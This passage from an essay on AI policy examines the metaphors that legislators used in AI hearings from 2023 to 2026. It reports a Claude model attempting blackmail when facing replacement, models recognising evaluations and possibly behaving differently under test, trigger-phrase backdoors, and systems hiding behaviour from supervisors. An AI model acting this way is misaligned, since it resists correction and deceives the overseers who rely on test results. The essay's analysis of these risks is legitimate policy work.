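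Films may have contributed to the behaviour that worries peers. Goldsmith described the blackmail experiment about ten minutes after Fairfax recommended *Ex Machina*, and the two would have sounded like separate pieces of evidence. If Kutasov and colleagues are right, they are connected, because Claude had probably learned from science fiction how an AI facing replacement behaves. The experiment is still evidence that models can act on what they have learned from stories, which is dangerous when companies give them access to email, but it is weaker evidence that a machine would resist for the reasons given in the stories.

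Roman Yampolskiy echoed a different film in the committee session of December 2025. Sir Desmond Swayne asked whether people should prepare for superintelligence by stocking up and building a bunker. Yampolskiy said that bunkers wouldn't help, and that "the only way to win is not to play the game". This is almost the conclusion of *WarGames*. In the film, a military computer that controls nuclear missiles mistakes a simulation for a war it has to win. The officers can't unplug it, because the missile silos would treat the shutdown as a sign that the base had been destroyed, and launch. The computer eventually simulates every possible nuclear war, finds that nobody wins any of them and stops by itself. Yampolskiy needs companies and governments to reach the same conclusion about superintelligence, without being able to simulate the outcomes first.

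## Nuclear weapons, cars and social media as precedents

Yampolskiy wants governments and companies to agree never to build superintelligence, and such an agreement needs an institution to enforce it. Legislators looking for one usually start with something they already regulate. The main difference between a precedent and a story is that a precedent gives them an institution to copy. Legislators who accept that AI is like nuclear weapons can copy an agency with inspectors, a budget and decades of treaty law, while the King Midas story leaves them to work out what the government should do. But the agency may work only because of some property of plutonium that AI doesn't share.

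### Counting plutonium and counting chips

At the Senate hearing of 16 May 2023, Durbin asked how an American agency could control AI that came from abroad. Altman admitted that calling for a global body sounded naive, but said "We've done it before with the IAEA", according to Hendrix. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, inspects countries to check that they are not diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons. Altman thought something similar could work for AI because advanced chips were in limited supply and the United States had power over the companies involved.

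The International Atomic Energy Agency relies heavily on tracking quantities of nuclear material. It treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb, so if a plant's records show 100 kilograms and inspectors find 90, the plant has to explain a shortfall large enough to make one. The nearest equivalent in AI is the advanced chip. Few companies can make the best ones, and developers need enormous numbers of them to train a leading model.

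Lord Markham told the House of Lords on 29 January 2026 that North Korea had acquired nuclear weapons even though they need huge, visible infrastructure. He said superintelligence would need fewer resources and be "much easier to hide", according to Hansard. He was probably wrong about training the largest models. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated in June 2025 that the AI industry would need 50 gigawatts of power by 2027, according to *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), the official transcript of a hearing of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. That is about as much as Great Britain uses at its winter peak.

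Markham's worry is more convincing once training is over. The finished model is a file that a thief could carry away on a few hard drives, and some developers publish theirs for anyone to download. Counting chips also reveals little about how they are used, since the same data centre could train a model that predicts protein structures or one that deceives its testers. The count may also miss smuggled chips. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told the House committee of an estimate that smugglers had taken 100,000 advanced chips to China in one year.

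Another witness, the defence analyst Thomas Mahnken, said nuclear export controls had worked fairly well because the technology was well defined and few people had the know-how. AI know-how, by contrast, is spread across published papers and thousands of employees who change jobs.

Lord Hunt argued more broadly in the January debate that countries have made treaties in worse times than these. He cited a nuclear de-escalation treaty of the 1980s and the Chemical Weapons Convention of the 1990s, and said over 98% of nations had ratified "those agreements". That is true of the chemical weapons treaty, but the nuclear treaty he seems to have meant, on intermediate-range missiles, was between the United States and the Soviet Union, and the United States left it in 2019.

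Lord Clement-Jones said in the same debate that within two years every country had signed the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Only 24 countries and the European Community signed at first, and universal ratification took until 2009. The treaty still worked very well, partly because manufacturers could sell substitutes. AI companies could likewise switch to narrow systems, but they would have to give up the product they most want to build.

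Yampolskiy compared AI to weapons of mass destruction, which include biological weapons. These may be the closest match to AI, since germs can copy themselves and can be hidden in a small laboratory. They are also the least encouraging precedent, because the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors and the Soviet Union ran a vast secret programme for years after joining it.

### A bomb has no goals

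In *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, a commentary for the defence think tank RUSI, former Defence Secretary Lord Browne explains where the nuclear comparison fails. He writes that a nuclear weapon is "an instrument rather than an agent" and cannot improve itself, copy itself or resist shutdown. He thinks a superintelligent system could do all three.

Browne also recalls that some Manhattan Project scientists feared that testing an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. They calculated that this was extraordinarily unlikely and went ahead. They could calculate the risk because they had a theory of how atomic nuclei react. Nobody has a comparable theory of which goals an AI system will acquire in training. This is a good reason for caution, though it doesn't show that the risk is high.

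A bomb has no goals, so the main question about it is who holds it. Senator Josh Hawley opened his remarks in May 2023 by asking whether AI would be more like the printing press or the atom bomb, and then asked "How will we use it?" Altman later told the senators to think of GPT-4 as "a tool, not a creature". That was reasonable advice about GPT-4, but a senator who applied it to every future system would have no reason to ask about the goals a system learns in training.

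The June 2025 hearing shows how quickly a legislator can move from asking what AI pursues to asking who controls it. After playing his clip from *The Matrix*, Krishnamoorthi said it showed an AI army that had "broken loose from human control". Moments later he said that China was making an all-out push to dominate artificial general intelligence, which would lead to surveillance and suppression of Americans. This second concern assumes that China could control the AI, but an army that had escaped human control would be no use to China either.

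Neal Dunn asked Clark whether Claude's attempt at blackmail should worry him. Clark said no, because American companies study such behaviour and publish the results, whereas nobody would know if Chinese models did the same. Dunn then asked whether Chinese AI could behave well for six months and then change. Clark said that a developer can make a model seem fine until it receives a trigger phrase, and that his company would need about a month to check one model for this. His answer was accurate, but it concerned misuse, in which somebody plants the behaviour on purpose, and nobody had planted Claude's attempt at blackmail.

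### The race with China

John Moolenaar, who chaired the June hearing, called AI "the space race of the 21st century" and said the country was in a new Cold War. Representative Ritchie Torres wanted the urgency of the Manhattan Project and asked Clark whether that was a false analogy. Clark called it partly a "dis-analogy" because private companies had created advanced AI, but he liked the idea of keeping the energy and computing power in the United States.

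The Senate Commerce Committee titled its hearing of 8 May 2025 "Winning the AI Race". Ted Cruz, the committee's chair, said America had to beat China, according to the Tech Policy Press transcript. Senator Tim Sheehy joked to the executives testifying that he worried less about Skynet with them "behind the wheel", then asked each to say in five words what they needed from government to win.

Witnesses and senators had different ideas of what winning the AI race meant. Brad Smith of Microsoft said the winner would be the country whose technology the rest of the world adopted. Senator Brian Schatz wanted American values to prevail, and said "we need to understand what we're racing for". In June, Beall told the House committee that there were two races, one with China for commercial and military advantage and another towards superintelligence. Beall described the second as "humanity against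 time", because people might lose control of what they built.

The race comparison makes slowing down look like losing. Representative Dusty Johnson said that safety and speed seemed to be conflicting values, and asked whether America might lose the race by getting safety right. Clark said he saw no trade-off so far. When Johnson asked Mahnken whether too much attention to safety could reduce speed, Mahnken said "Absolutely".

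Serious arguments support talking about a race. Companies and governments are competing, and one that stopped alone might give the lead to a less careful competitor. In 2023 Senator Cory Booker dismissed a proposed six-month pause because nobody would enforce it. A country that is well ahead can also use some of its lead for testing. And Beall used the race to get members' attention before asking for a classified programme to measure the risk of losing control, which they might otherwise have ignored.

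How far this justifies rushing depends on the risk of losing control of AI. Suppose a country scores 10 for winning and 0 for coming second, and both countries score −100 if control is lost. If both are careful, nobody loses control and each has an even chance of winning. If either rushes, there is some chance of losing control. If that doesn't happen, a country that rushed alone wins, and two that rushed have even chances. The table gives your country's average score.

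| What the other country does | You are careful, 2% risk | You rush, 2% risk | You are careful, 10% risk | You rush, 10% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is careful | 5 | 7.8 | 5 | −1 |
| Rushes | −2 | 2.9 | −10 | −5.5 |

At a 2% risk, a country does better by rushing whatever the other country does, even though both would prefer that neither rushed. At 10%, rushing is the better choice only if the other country rushes too. Above about 4.5%, where the switch occurs, each country mainly needs assurance that the other is being careful, so inspections become more valuable than speed. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, took roughly this position when he said he would support a pause if other companies and countries joined it. Hunt quoted his remark to the Lords.

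In the table, losing control of a system does the same harm whoever built it. Most talk of a race leaves this out. Representative Jill Tokuda asked in June whether China or Russia might lose control of their own systems, with consequences for everyone, but her time ran out and she requested written answers. If the answer is yes, America has an interest in Chinese safety research. Beall did suggest a "narrow dialogue" with China about superintelligence.

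Members tended to interpret warnings about AI as warnings about China. Representative Nathaniel Moran asked what red line the Chinese must not cross. Beall named a system that can build its own successors, a red line that would apply in any country. Moran agreed that it was critical and said, "We have to win this race."

Altman's position changed a good deal between his two Senate appearances. In 2023 he proposed an agency to license the most capable models. In 2025, when Cruz asked him about a "heavy-handed prior approval" process, he said it would be "disastrous". But Cruz's question was leading, and Altman also told Schatz that self-regulation was not enough. Altman said he had become more afraid of policy going too far as he learned how the world works. He was also running a much larger business by then, so we can't attribute the change to the race metaphor.

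### Crash tests, licences and recalls

Senators referred to many other regulators in May 2023. Lindsey Graham pointed out that nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a license from a commission. Booker listed the agencies that regulate cars. Marcus had already proposed a review like the one for medicines. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that a developer should have to make a "safety case", explaining to outside scientists why the benefits outweigh the harms.

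Under these regimes, regulators step in at different times. Americans can't buy a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration has approved it, and an airliner can't carry passengers until the aviation regulator has certified its design. Car makers in the United States certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and the regulator can order a recall afterwards. A legislator who wants AI regulated "like cars" may therefore be asking for much less than one who wants it regulated "like aircraft".

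Industry witnesses sometimes cited a precedent but left out the role of regulation. Soon after calling prior approval disastrous, Altman said people want to trust AI as they trust an aeroplane, without doing the safety testing themselves. People can trust aeroplanes this way partly because aeroplanes need prior approval. Clark told Johnson that airbags and seat belts had helped the car market grow. But Congress passed a law in 1991 requiring airbags in every new car, after years of resistance from the industry.

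Marcus's safety case applies well to the alignment problem because it makes the developer responsible for showing that a system is safe, without requiring legislators to know in advance which tests matter. Clinical trials are harder to apply to AI. A tablet that passes a trial contains the same drug when a pharmacist sells it, but people can give an AI model new tools after its review. Marcus cited AutoGPT, which let a model write code and use the internet. Outsiders released it within weeks of OpenAI's plug-ins for ChatGPT.

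There is also no agreed standard for an aligned system to meet. When Representative Ro Khanna asked about mandatory outside checks, Clark said it was too early for them because government and industry first had to agree on the tests. The voluntary tests covered weapons and some cyberattacks, which are mostly forms of misuse.

The most serious difference is that an AI model may detect that it is being tested and change its behavior, which other products normally can't do. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a certain reaction, doctors can be about 95% confident that the true rate among similar patients is below one in 1,000. The same calculation works for an AI model only if the model behaves the same way outside the test.

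In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given one of each, the best model would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Bengio and colleagues reported that models were regularly spotting tests by 2026. A pass is less informative when a model recognises the test, although recognising it doesn't prove that the model will cheat.

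In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected emissions tests and reduced emissions only during them. Researchers had found the discrepancy by measuring emissions on ordinary roads, and AI regulators could similarly monitor systems in use. But Volkswagen's engineers had written the cheating software deliberately, so investigators could find both the code and the people responsible. An AI model might learn to behave differently under test without anyone intending it, and monitoring would detect some failures too late to prevent the harm.

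Lord Strasburger told the House of Lords in January 2026 that even a 1% risk of catastrophe would be "unthinkable in aviation". He was right about aviation, where engineers can calculate the risk of a crash from known parts and millions of flights. The 5% to 20% risk he quoted for AI came from experts' opinions. His comparison is a fair argument about how much risk people should accept, but it isn't evidence of how large the risk from AI is.

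Recalls work better for some AI systems than for cars. A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it in an afternoon, and Marcus thought Microsoft should have withdrawn its Bing chatbot. But nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

### Grown, not built

According to Parallel Parliament, Baroness Foster told peers on 8 January 2026 that modern AI systems are "grown" rather than built piece by piece like a machine. She concluded that nobody, including the developers, understands the AI they create. Beall had told the House committee much the same in June 2025, adding that it was "alchemy" and that there was no science in it.

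A small example shows what they meant. Suppose a program has to learn to turn 2 into 6 using a multiplier that starts at 1. Its first answer is 2, which is too low, so the training procedure raises the multiplier in proportion to the error. With a typical rule, the multiplier goes to 2.6, then 2.92, then 2.98, and settles at 3. The programmer wrote the procedure and supplied the example but never typed the 3. Developers train language models in broadly this way, but a model may have hundreds of billions of such numbers, and nobody can say what most of them do.

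"Grown" is therefore a good description of how a model gets its behaviour, and it helps explain how a learned goal can differ from the intended one. It is less accurate in other ways. Developers choose the model's structure, data and rewards, and after training the model's numbers normally stay fixed unless somebody retrains it, whereas a plant keeps growing by itself.

"No one understands" is also too strong. In 2024 Anthropic's researchers found a pattern of activity in one of their models that corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When they strengthened it, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. OpenAI predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with no more than a thousandth of the computing power. Both are scientific results, though neither would reveal whether a model had acquired a dangerous goal. Two peers quoted the head of Anthropic as saying people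 understand perhaps 3% of how these systems work, which was a guess.

Governments can also regulate a technology before anyone understands how it works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, but trials could still show that it worked. Trials are less reliable for AI, mainly because a model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

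The metaphor could also make developers seem less responsible than they are, by likening a bad system to a bad harvest. Baroness Kidron, who spoke a few minutes before Foster, said that advanced AI becomes unsafe "by design" when companies develop it for profit and without accountability. Her view is compatible with Foster's, because a company can choose to release something it knows it doesn't understand.

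Moran explained the idea to the House committee without any metaphor. He said programmers used to write each rule, but now the system "effectively writes the rules" itself. A minute or so later, Beall told him that AI was grown, so Moran can't have got his understanding from that remark.

### Late for social media, early for embryos

Blumenthal said in May 2023 that Congress had "failed to meet the moment on social media" and should act on AI before the risks became real. Durbin, Graham and Chris Coons expressed similar regrets. Baroness Browning told the Lords in January 2026 that people had learned far too late to deal with the internet's harms.

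Cruz drew the opposite lesson from the same history. In May 2025 he praised Congress for its light touch in the 1990s, citing the Telecommunications Act of 1996 as an example. That act contained Section 230, which protects websites from liability for much of what their users post, and which Blumenthal had called a mistake not to repeat. The precedent couldn't settle their disagreement because Cruz judged it by jobs and investment and Blumenthal by harm to children.

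The lesson from social media is mostly about timing. As companies grow and users come to depend on them, rules that would have been easy to impose at the start become difficult. Legislators can still regulate social media 20 years late, but if people lose control of an AI system, there may be no later opportunity. Lawsuits, which Hawley preferred to a new agency in 2023, also work best when courts still function and the company can still pay damages.

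The comparison also draws attention to social media's harms. Senator Bernie Moreno used it in 2025 to ask Altman about protecting children, and Altman agreed that he wouldn't want an AI bot to be his child's best friend. Protecting children matters a great deal to parents, but Congress could pass an excellent law on children's chatbots without advancing alignment at all. Altman objected to the comparison at both hearings, arguing that people use ChatGPT one to one.

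Legislators can regret acting late on one technology without learning how to act early on the next. As the social scientist David Collingridge pointed out in 1980, nobody knows enough about a new technology's effects to regulate it well, and by the time they do, the technology is hard to change.

Baroness Harding gave an example of a committee that managed it. From 1982 to 1984, the philosopher Mary Warnock led a British inquiry into fertility treatment and embryo research, which proposed a 14-day limit on keeping human embryos alive in a laboratory. Harding said that scientists could then keep them alive for only a couple of days, and that the rule had lasted 40 years. Hunt repeated the example three weeks later.

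Harding understated what scientists could do, since a British team had reported in 1971 that it had grown embryos for about five days. The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation was already four years old when the committee began. But she was right about the limit itself, because Parliament made it law in 1990 and researchers did not come close to 14 days until 2016.

The 14-day rule on embryo research worked partly because it was easy to apply. Researchers only had to count days, and the limit matched a visible change: at about two weeks a line forms in the embryo, after which it can no longer split into twins. Superintelligence has no such clear marker, although Beall's suggestion of a system that can build its own successors is a reasonable candidate. Breaking the embryo rule was also less profitable than building more capable AI is.

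Harding wanted ethicists and philosophers to help decide "what we want it to do", because the government's AI Security Institute studies only what models currently do. Someone does have to make that decision. But once Warnock's limit was law, an embryologist could obey it by discarding a dish, whereas AI developers would have to solve the alignment problem before they could comply, even if everyone agreed on what an AI system should do.

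### Guardrails

Nearly everyone at these hearings wanted "guardrails". Montgomery of IBM asked for them in 2023 while warning against slamming the brakes on innovation. In June 2025 Representative Seth Moulton wanted federal ones, and Beall thought there might be room to discuss "superintelligence guardrails" with China.

A guardrail stands at the edge of a road and stops a car that has drifted off course. Engineers who install one assume that they know where the drop is, and that a driver is steering and wants to stay on the road. The metaphor fits some AI safeguards well. For example, a filter that blocks requests for help with a biological weapon does nothing until a user makes such a request.

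The guardrail metaphor is a poor fit when an AI system has learned the wrong goal, because the problem is the goal itself. Such a system could look for ways around its restrictions, so someone would still have to find out what its goal was.

The word "guardrails" is probably popular because it is vague. Altman told the Commerce Committee in May 2025 that "of course" there should be some guardrails. Schatz credited the word to him and said that most people understood that guardrails were necessary. Neither said what the guardrails should stop.

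## Congress from 2023 to 2026: which metaphors members repeated

A comparison that explains what might go wrong inside an AI system is harder to repeat than a vague word such as "guardrails". A Senate Judiciary subcommittee heard several such comparisons on 25 July 2023. Its witnesses were Stuart Russell; Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks; and Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic. The committee's official transcript shows who made each comparison and who, if anyone, repeated it.

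### The email and the king

In his opening statement, Russell reminded senators of Turing's 1951 warning that machines would take control, and said people had almost completely ignored it. He compared this to an alien civilisation emailing to announce its arrival and receiving the reply, "Humanity is currently out of the office." He added that humanity was now back and had read the email.

Less than a minute later, Russell said in one sentence that the core problem in his research was that AI systems pursue fixed objectives which people have specified wrongly, and he gave its name, "the so-called King Midas problem". He went straight on to social media without telling the myth, so a senator who had forgotten it learned only a name from the reference.

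Senator Richard Blumenthal, the chair, spoke next and took up Russell's email metaphor. He said people had to be "back in the office to answer that email", which was really "a siren blaring". A siren is more urgent than an email, but it conveys only that danger is near. Blumenthal kept some of Russell's meaning by warning of what AI would do if nobody controlled it. But his question was about threats to the 2024 election, and the witnesses discussed forms of misuse such as deepfakes, trolls and foreign disinformation rather than machines taking control, which was the reason for Russell's urgency.

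The email is also slightly misleading, because people are building AI themselves and could decide not to. In the story, the aliens would arrive whatever people did, so the only human failing is inattention.

The name Midas appears once in the whole oral record, and no senator referred to the myth in other words. The idea behind the myth did come up again, because it helped a bill that Senator Amy Klobuchar supported. The bill was meant to make social media companies share data with researchers, and she asked Russell why that access mattered. He described the same problem as the myth when he said that recommendation systems can shift public opinion in ways that are "probably not deliberate".

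Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee gave her own example, saying that the country singer Martina McBride had tried to build a playlist on Spotify and had to refresh it 13 times before a song by a woman came up. A system that recommends whatever people already play could produce that result by ignoring variety, without anyone at Spotify wanting it, though the anecdote doesn't establish the cause. Russell could have described this as a possible King Midas problem, but Blackburn ended by asking how musicians would make a living, so he talked about copyright.

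### Comparisons that senators accepted or refused

Blumenthal was the only senator who accepted any of the witnesses' comparisons. He chaired the hearing and spoke more than his colleagues, so he had the most opportunities to do so.

Blumenthal had read at least some of the written testimony, because he quoted a story from Russell's. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford said that anyone who expected to get power from atoms was "talking moonshine". The next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell tells the story as a warning against experts who call a technology impossible, but Blumenthal took encouragement from it. He said the Manhattan Project and the moon landing had also seemed unthinkable, so "we know how to do big things", and controlling AI was another big thing.

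Near the end of the hearing, Blumenthal returned to the subject of the film *Oppenheimer*, which had opened four days earlier. Bengio was arguing that governments should check powerful models before anyone releases them for download, and quoted Geoffrey Hinton: "If nuclear bombs were software, would you allow open source of nuclear bombs?" Blumenthal called the comparison "apt". He said he had been reading a biography of Oppenheimer and now thought of nuclear bombs and nuclear energy whenever he thought about AI.

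Hinton's question is a good way to explain that a release is irreversible. Amodei made the same point without a metaphor when he said that a company can monitor a model it runs itself, change it or cut off a user, but can't do so after releasing it. The question is less fair about the size of the danger, because a bomb has one use, while Bengio himself said that dangerous programs were "a tiny minority" of open-source code. Like other comparisons with the bomb, the question also leaves out what goals a model has learned.

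Russell extended the nuclear comparison by imagining a company that sold enriched uranium in supermarkets. He said a label advising customers not to use more than three ounces in one place would not free the company from liability when somebody made a bomb. No senator repeated the analogy, although Blumenthal and Senator Josh Hawley had already introduced a bill to let people sue AI companies.

Amodei asked the senators to imagine themselves a few years after the invention of flight, looking at big machines without knowing which would crash. He wanted rules that could change as people learned more about what makes a machine safe, and thought this might matter more than any "static requirements". Blumenthal, who sits on the Armed Services Committee, called it "a very timely analogy" and began talking about military aircraft that fly largely by computer. He then concluded that the legislation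 needed specifics, which was reasonable, but Amodei had been more concerned that the specifics be easy to change.

Klobuchar rejected Russell's comparison between AI labels and credit card disclosures. She had complained that a small "Produced by AI" mark at the end of a fake political video would not help voters much. Russell agreed, and described how Congress had made credit card companies that hid their terms in 14 pages of tiny print put the main ones in large type at the front. Klobuchar replied that "you can't really compare a credit card" to somebody falsely announcing a nuclear explosion. Russell explained that he meant only the size of the label, and suggested a big red frame around the image. They wanted much the same thing, but Klobuchar judged the comparison by how serious the harms were, while Russell had chosen it to illustrate a remedy.

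### What the senators supplied themselves

Some experts had called for a pause in AI development. Blumenthal told the witnesses that he didn't expect one because there was "a gold rush", with everybody after the gold and few law enforcers in sight. He later used the image again to explain why companies cut corners. The metaphor describes competing companies fairly well, and it naturally leads to a demand for law enforcement. But in a gold rush the prospectors cause the trouble, not the gold, so the metaphor leaves out the possibility of an AI system with goals of its own.

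Russell had proposed that regulators recall any system that broke certain rules. Blumenthal, drawing on his experience as a former state attorney general, replied that many consumers ignore recalls and that there had to be "a cop on the AI beat". He also wanted the regulator to fund research, so that AI would get its own air bags and seat belts, but admitted that "the analogy is imperfect". He didn't explain why, but one reason is that car makers could install air bags once the law required them, whereas Russell had just told him that researchers had not yet solved the problem of controlling AI. Public money would therefore have to fund the invention of AI safety measures.

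Blumenthal's "safety brakes" was the metaphor that came closest to addressing loss of control. He took the phrase from Microsoft and used it for what Russell's opening statement had called a "kill switch", a proposed requirement that developers be able to shut a system down. Blumenthal said that a model spreading like a virus seemed "a bit like science fiction", but that the brakes could be very important if it happened. Amodei agreed, and added that tests would sometimes pass a system that later turned out to be unsafe. This was the only time that afternoon that a senator connected a metaphor both to a danger from the system itself and to a specific legal requirement.

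"You want to talk about a dystopia?" Hawley asked, and described a world in which two or three corporations controlled AI and were "basically governments unto themselves". He used the word again for an industry that paid workers in Kenya as little as $1.46 an hour to screen violent and abusive text for ChatGPT. Hawley was concerned with how to keep a few companies from having power over everyone else, rather than with Russell's question of how people can keep power over machines. Even perfectly aligned AI could make that concentration of corporate power worse.

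Blumenthal closed with a Greek myth, saying he didn't know who "the Prometheus" of AI was, but somebody had to make sure that people used the fire productively. He may have got the comparison from reading *American Prometheus*, the biography that the Oppenheimer film draws on. Fire is a tool that can get out of control, but people can learn to handle it without considering its goals, because it has none.

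| Metaphor | Speaker | Uptake | Remedy attached |
|---|---|---|---|
| King Midas | Russell | None | None in that sentence |
| Email from aliens | Russell | Blumenthal turned it into a siren | Control of AI, unspecified |
| Rutherford's "moonshine" | Russell, in writing | Blumenthal, as encouragement | Government action on a large scale |
| "Ministry of Truth" | Russell, as something to avoid | Blumenthal repeated it | Labels without censorship |
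| Credit card small print | Russell | Klobuchar refused it | Large, clear labels |
| Early aircraft | Amodei | Blumenthal called it "timely" | Tests that change with knowledge |
| Open-source nuclear bombs | Bengio, quoting Hinton | Blumenthal called it "apt" | Checks before release |
| Uranium in supermarkets | Russell | None | Liability |
| Safety brakes | Blumenthal, from Microsoft | Amodei agreed | A way to shut systems down |
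| Gold rush | Blumenthal | He repeated it himself | Law enforcement |
| Cop on the beat, air bags | Blumenthal | None | An agency that enforces rules and funds safety research |
| Dystopia | Hawley | He repeated it himself | Limits on corporate power, fair labour practices |
| Prometheus's fire | Blumenthal | None, as the hearing was ending | Federal investment |

The comparisons probably had little effect on what Blumenthal wanted. He said in his opening remarks, before any witness spoke, that he had "come to the conclusion" that AI needed a regulatory agency. Written testimony could have influenced him earlier, but his metaphors of a cop and a gold rush illustrated a position he already held.

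### A plain definition fares no better

Plain language might work where the myth failed, and Bengio tried it with the senators. He said alignment means getting AI to "act as intended, in agreement with our values and norms". He listed it as one of four things governments could influence, along with who has access to AI, how intelligent it is and how much it can do in the world.

No senator used the word in that sense. Hawley came closest when he worried about a language model "aligned and integrated and folded into Search". Senators paid much more attention to access, including in the long discussion of open-source models, perhaps because a legislator can see how to restrict it.

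The senators did discuss the problem that alignment addresses. Blumenthal imagined a superhuman AI that decided "on its own" to create a pandemic virus or poison Washington's water supply. He asked for countermeasures against malicious people, mistakes by AI and "malign operation of AI itself". This list nearly separates misuse from misalignment, but he had drawn a similar distinction before Bengio spoke. "Malign" also suggests a machine that wishes people harm, whereas Bengio had described a system whose strategies don't fit human values.

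Hawley went further into Anthropic's training method. Amodei explained that the company trains its model Claude against a written set of principles, which it calls a constitution. Hawley asked whether Anthropic also told Claude "not to help massive companies make a profit". He said that what counts as ethical depends on who controls the technology. This is a real problem, because a system that does exactly what its owner intends can still harm everyone else. Amodei had also warned him repeatedly that the training was imperfect, but Hawley never asked how often Claude failed to follow its principles.

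In this hearing, a point's usefulness to a senator seems to have mattered more than whether the witness told it as a story. Neither the Midas story nor Bengio's definition did much to help Klobuchar, who had a data bill, Blumenthal, who wanted an agency, or Hawley, who wanted a right to sue.

### A mirror, a heart and a closed meeting

On 8 November 2023 the Senate Homeland Security committee held a hearing called "The Philosophy of AI". Nobody mentioned Midas, gorillas or paperclips, according to the transcript in Adkins (2023), *Senate Homeland Security Committee Considers Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence*. Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, compared AI to a mirror. She said that developers train AI on records of what people have done, so it reflects "very old patterns", including old prejudices, and that people then look to it to learn what they value.

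The mirror metaphor explains bias well, and it resembles Russell's account of language models that pick up human goals by imitation. It doesn't fit systems that developers reward for results, because such a model can learn to cheat on its tests without imitating anyone. Vallor also objected to people who talk about AI as a natural force that has arrived, which is roughly how Russell's email about aliens portrays it.

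Soon afterwards, Senator Jacky Rosen, a former computer programmer, agreed with Vallor that human values are "baked into the system", but she did not repeat the mirror metaphor. After Vallor had explained when accuracy matters more than efficiency, Rosen said a brain wasn't enough and asked, "Will it have a heart?" AI would be plenty smart, she said, "but we need more". This is close to the argument behind the paperclip maximizer, that an intelligent system won't necessarily have good goals. However, "heart" suggests that the problem is a lack of feeling, and a machine could have the right goals without feeling anything.

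Senator Ron Johnson was more pessimistic. He had read science fiction all his life and thought its writers "unbelievably prescient". He compared AI to gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a virus more dangerous in order to prepare a defence. He believed such research had got out of hand in the pandemic, though he conceded that nobody knew the exact origin. When Vallor answered that regulation had made flying safer than driving, Johnson called regulating transport "completely different", and said the same of nuclear power, because AI could start to learn and perhaps become self-aware. Most comparisons with regulated products leave out this difference, and Johnson took it as a reason to doubt that Congress could do anything. Vallor later accepted that nobody could "cut and paste" aviation's rules.

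A month later, on 6 December, senators held a forum titled "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". They met in private, so the written statements show what experts told them but not how senators interpreted it. Russell repeated the King Midas problem, calling it the "most obvious failure mode". He also proposed that regulators remove any system that copies itself or breaks into other computers, and that every copy of an open-source model contain code that lets a regulator shut it down. Events in 2026 most resembled this part of his statement, which he had not illustrated with a story.

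### Horses, a bear and a cake

The Judiciary subcommittee's hearing with former insiders from AI companies, on 17 September 2024, had the liveliest exchange of metaphors. In Hendrix's transcript, Blumenthal opened with his fear of seeing "the horse out of the barn", a metaphor he credited to the written testimony of David Evan Harris, formerly of Meta. Harris then told him that "not all the horses have left the barn". William Saunders, formerly of OpenAI, later said that rigorous testing would let people respond before the horse left, and Blumenthal used the metaphor again near the end.

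Few comparisons in these hearings spread to as many speakers as the horse leaving the barn. It is also one of the least informative, because it is only about timing, and speakers can use it without knowing why the horse wants to leave. It misdescribes the most irreversible case, because a farmer can usually catch a horse, but Harris himself said of models released for download that "you never get them back".

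Harris then told the senators that people in at least two very large technology companies tell a story in which regulators are a bear chasing the companies. The bear eats the slowest, so each company only needs to stay ahead of one other. Blumenthal replied that all the companies were following that strategy. Unlike the horse metaphor, the bear metaphor explains why a company might do just enough safety work to look better than its worst competitor. Both metaphors are about incentives, not what AI systems learn.

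Senator Alex Padilla asked Margaret Mitchell, a computer scientist who had worked at Google, to explain "in simple terms" why it matters that nobody understands how a model's training data affects its behaviour. She compared training to baking, saying that cooks know more egg makes a cake puffier but AI developers have no such recipes. Padilla, whose time was up, joked that the hearing had gone from the animal kingdom to baking and called the comparison "very effective". It gave him an accurate picture of why developers can't predict what a model will learn, though the transcript doesn't show whether he ever used it.

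Blumenthal also raised gain-of-function research, ten months after Johnson. He called the argument "analogous, not the same" and drew a more practical lesson, that the people who create something dangerous shouldn't be the only ones overseeing it. The comparison has merit. Laboratories create a hazard to study it, and the hazard might escape. AI companies likewise build systems with dangerous abilities and test them in enclosed environments. A virus has no goals, but a legislator who has thought about laboratory leaks will at least ask how AI systems are contained.

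Harris gave the senators a reason not to worry about understanding alignment. He had attended conferences at Russell's laboratory with hundreds of people trying to stop AI from eliminating humanity, and couldn't decide whether he agreed with them. But he wanted licensing, registration, liability and labels on AI content to address deepfakes and bias, and he found that they wanted nearly the same policies. Blumenthal told Harris he was "absolutely right" that the date of human-level AI wasn't that important.

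This is politically attractive, and licensing could help with both kinds of problem, but the overlap is only partial. Labelling fake videos would not address a system that hides its behaviour from its supervisors, which Saunders had described earlier in the hearing. If Congress passed only the policies that everyone could support without settling the question, it might pass labelling requirements and nothing else.

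### From Star Trek to real break-ins

By 2026 members of the House were worrying about AI more openly. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026), a news report on a subcommittee roundtable of 16 April, quotes Representative Maxwell Frost, who doubted that Congress would act: "we fast forward ten years, and the house is on fire". Representative Eli Crane asked whether the AI race might mean "engineering our own destruction". Representative Eric Burlison, by contrast, said that one company's automated manufacturing was the closest thing to *Star Trek* he had ever seen. Reporters tend to pick vivid lines, so the article doesn't show what else members said.

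Members expressed two of their worries at that roundtable without metaphors. Many talked about Mythos, a model that Anthropic had restricted to selected customers because it could break into computer systems. Representative John McGuire feared that an AI system might stop American forces from taking lethal action because it had its own view of moral behaviour. He was describing an alignment problem from the user's side, in which the system's values differ from those of the people giving it orders, whether or not its obedience would be desirable.

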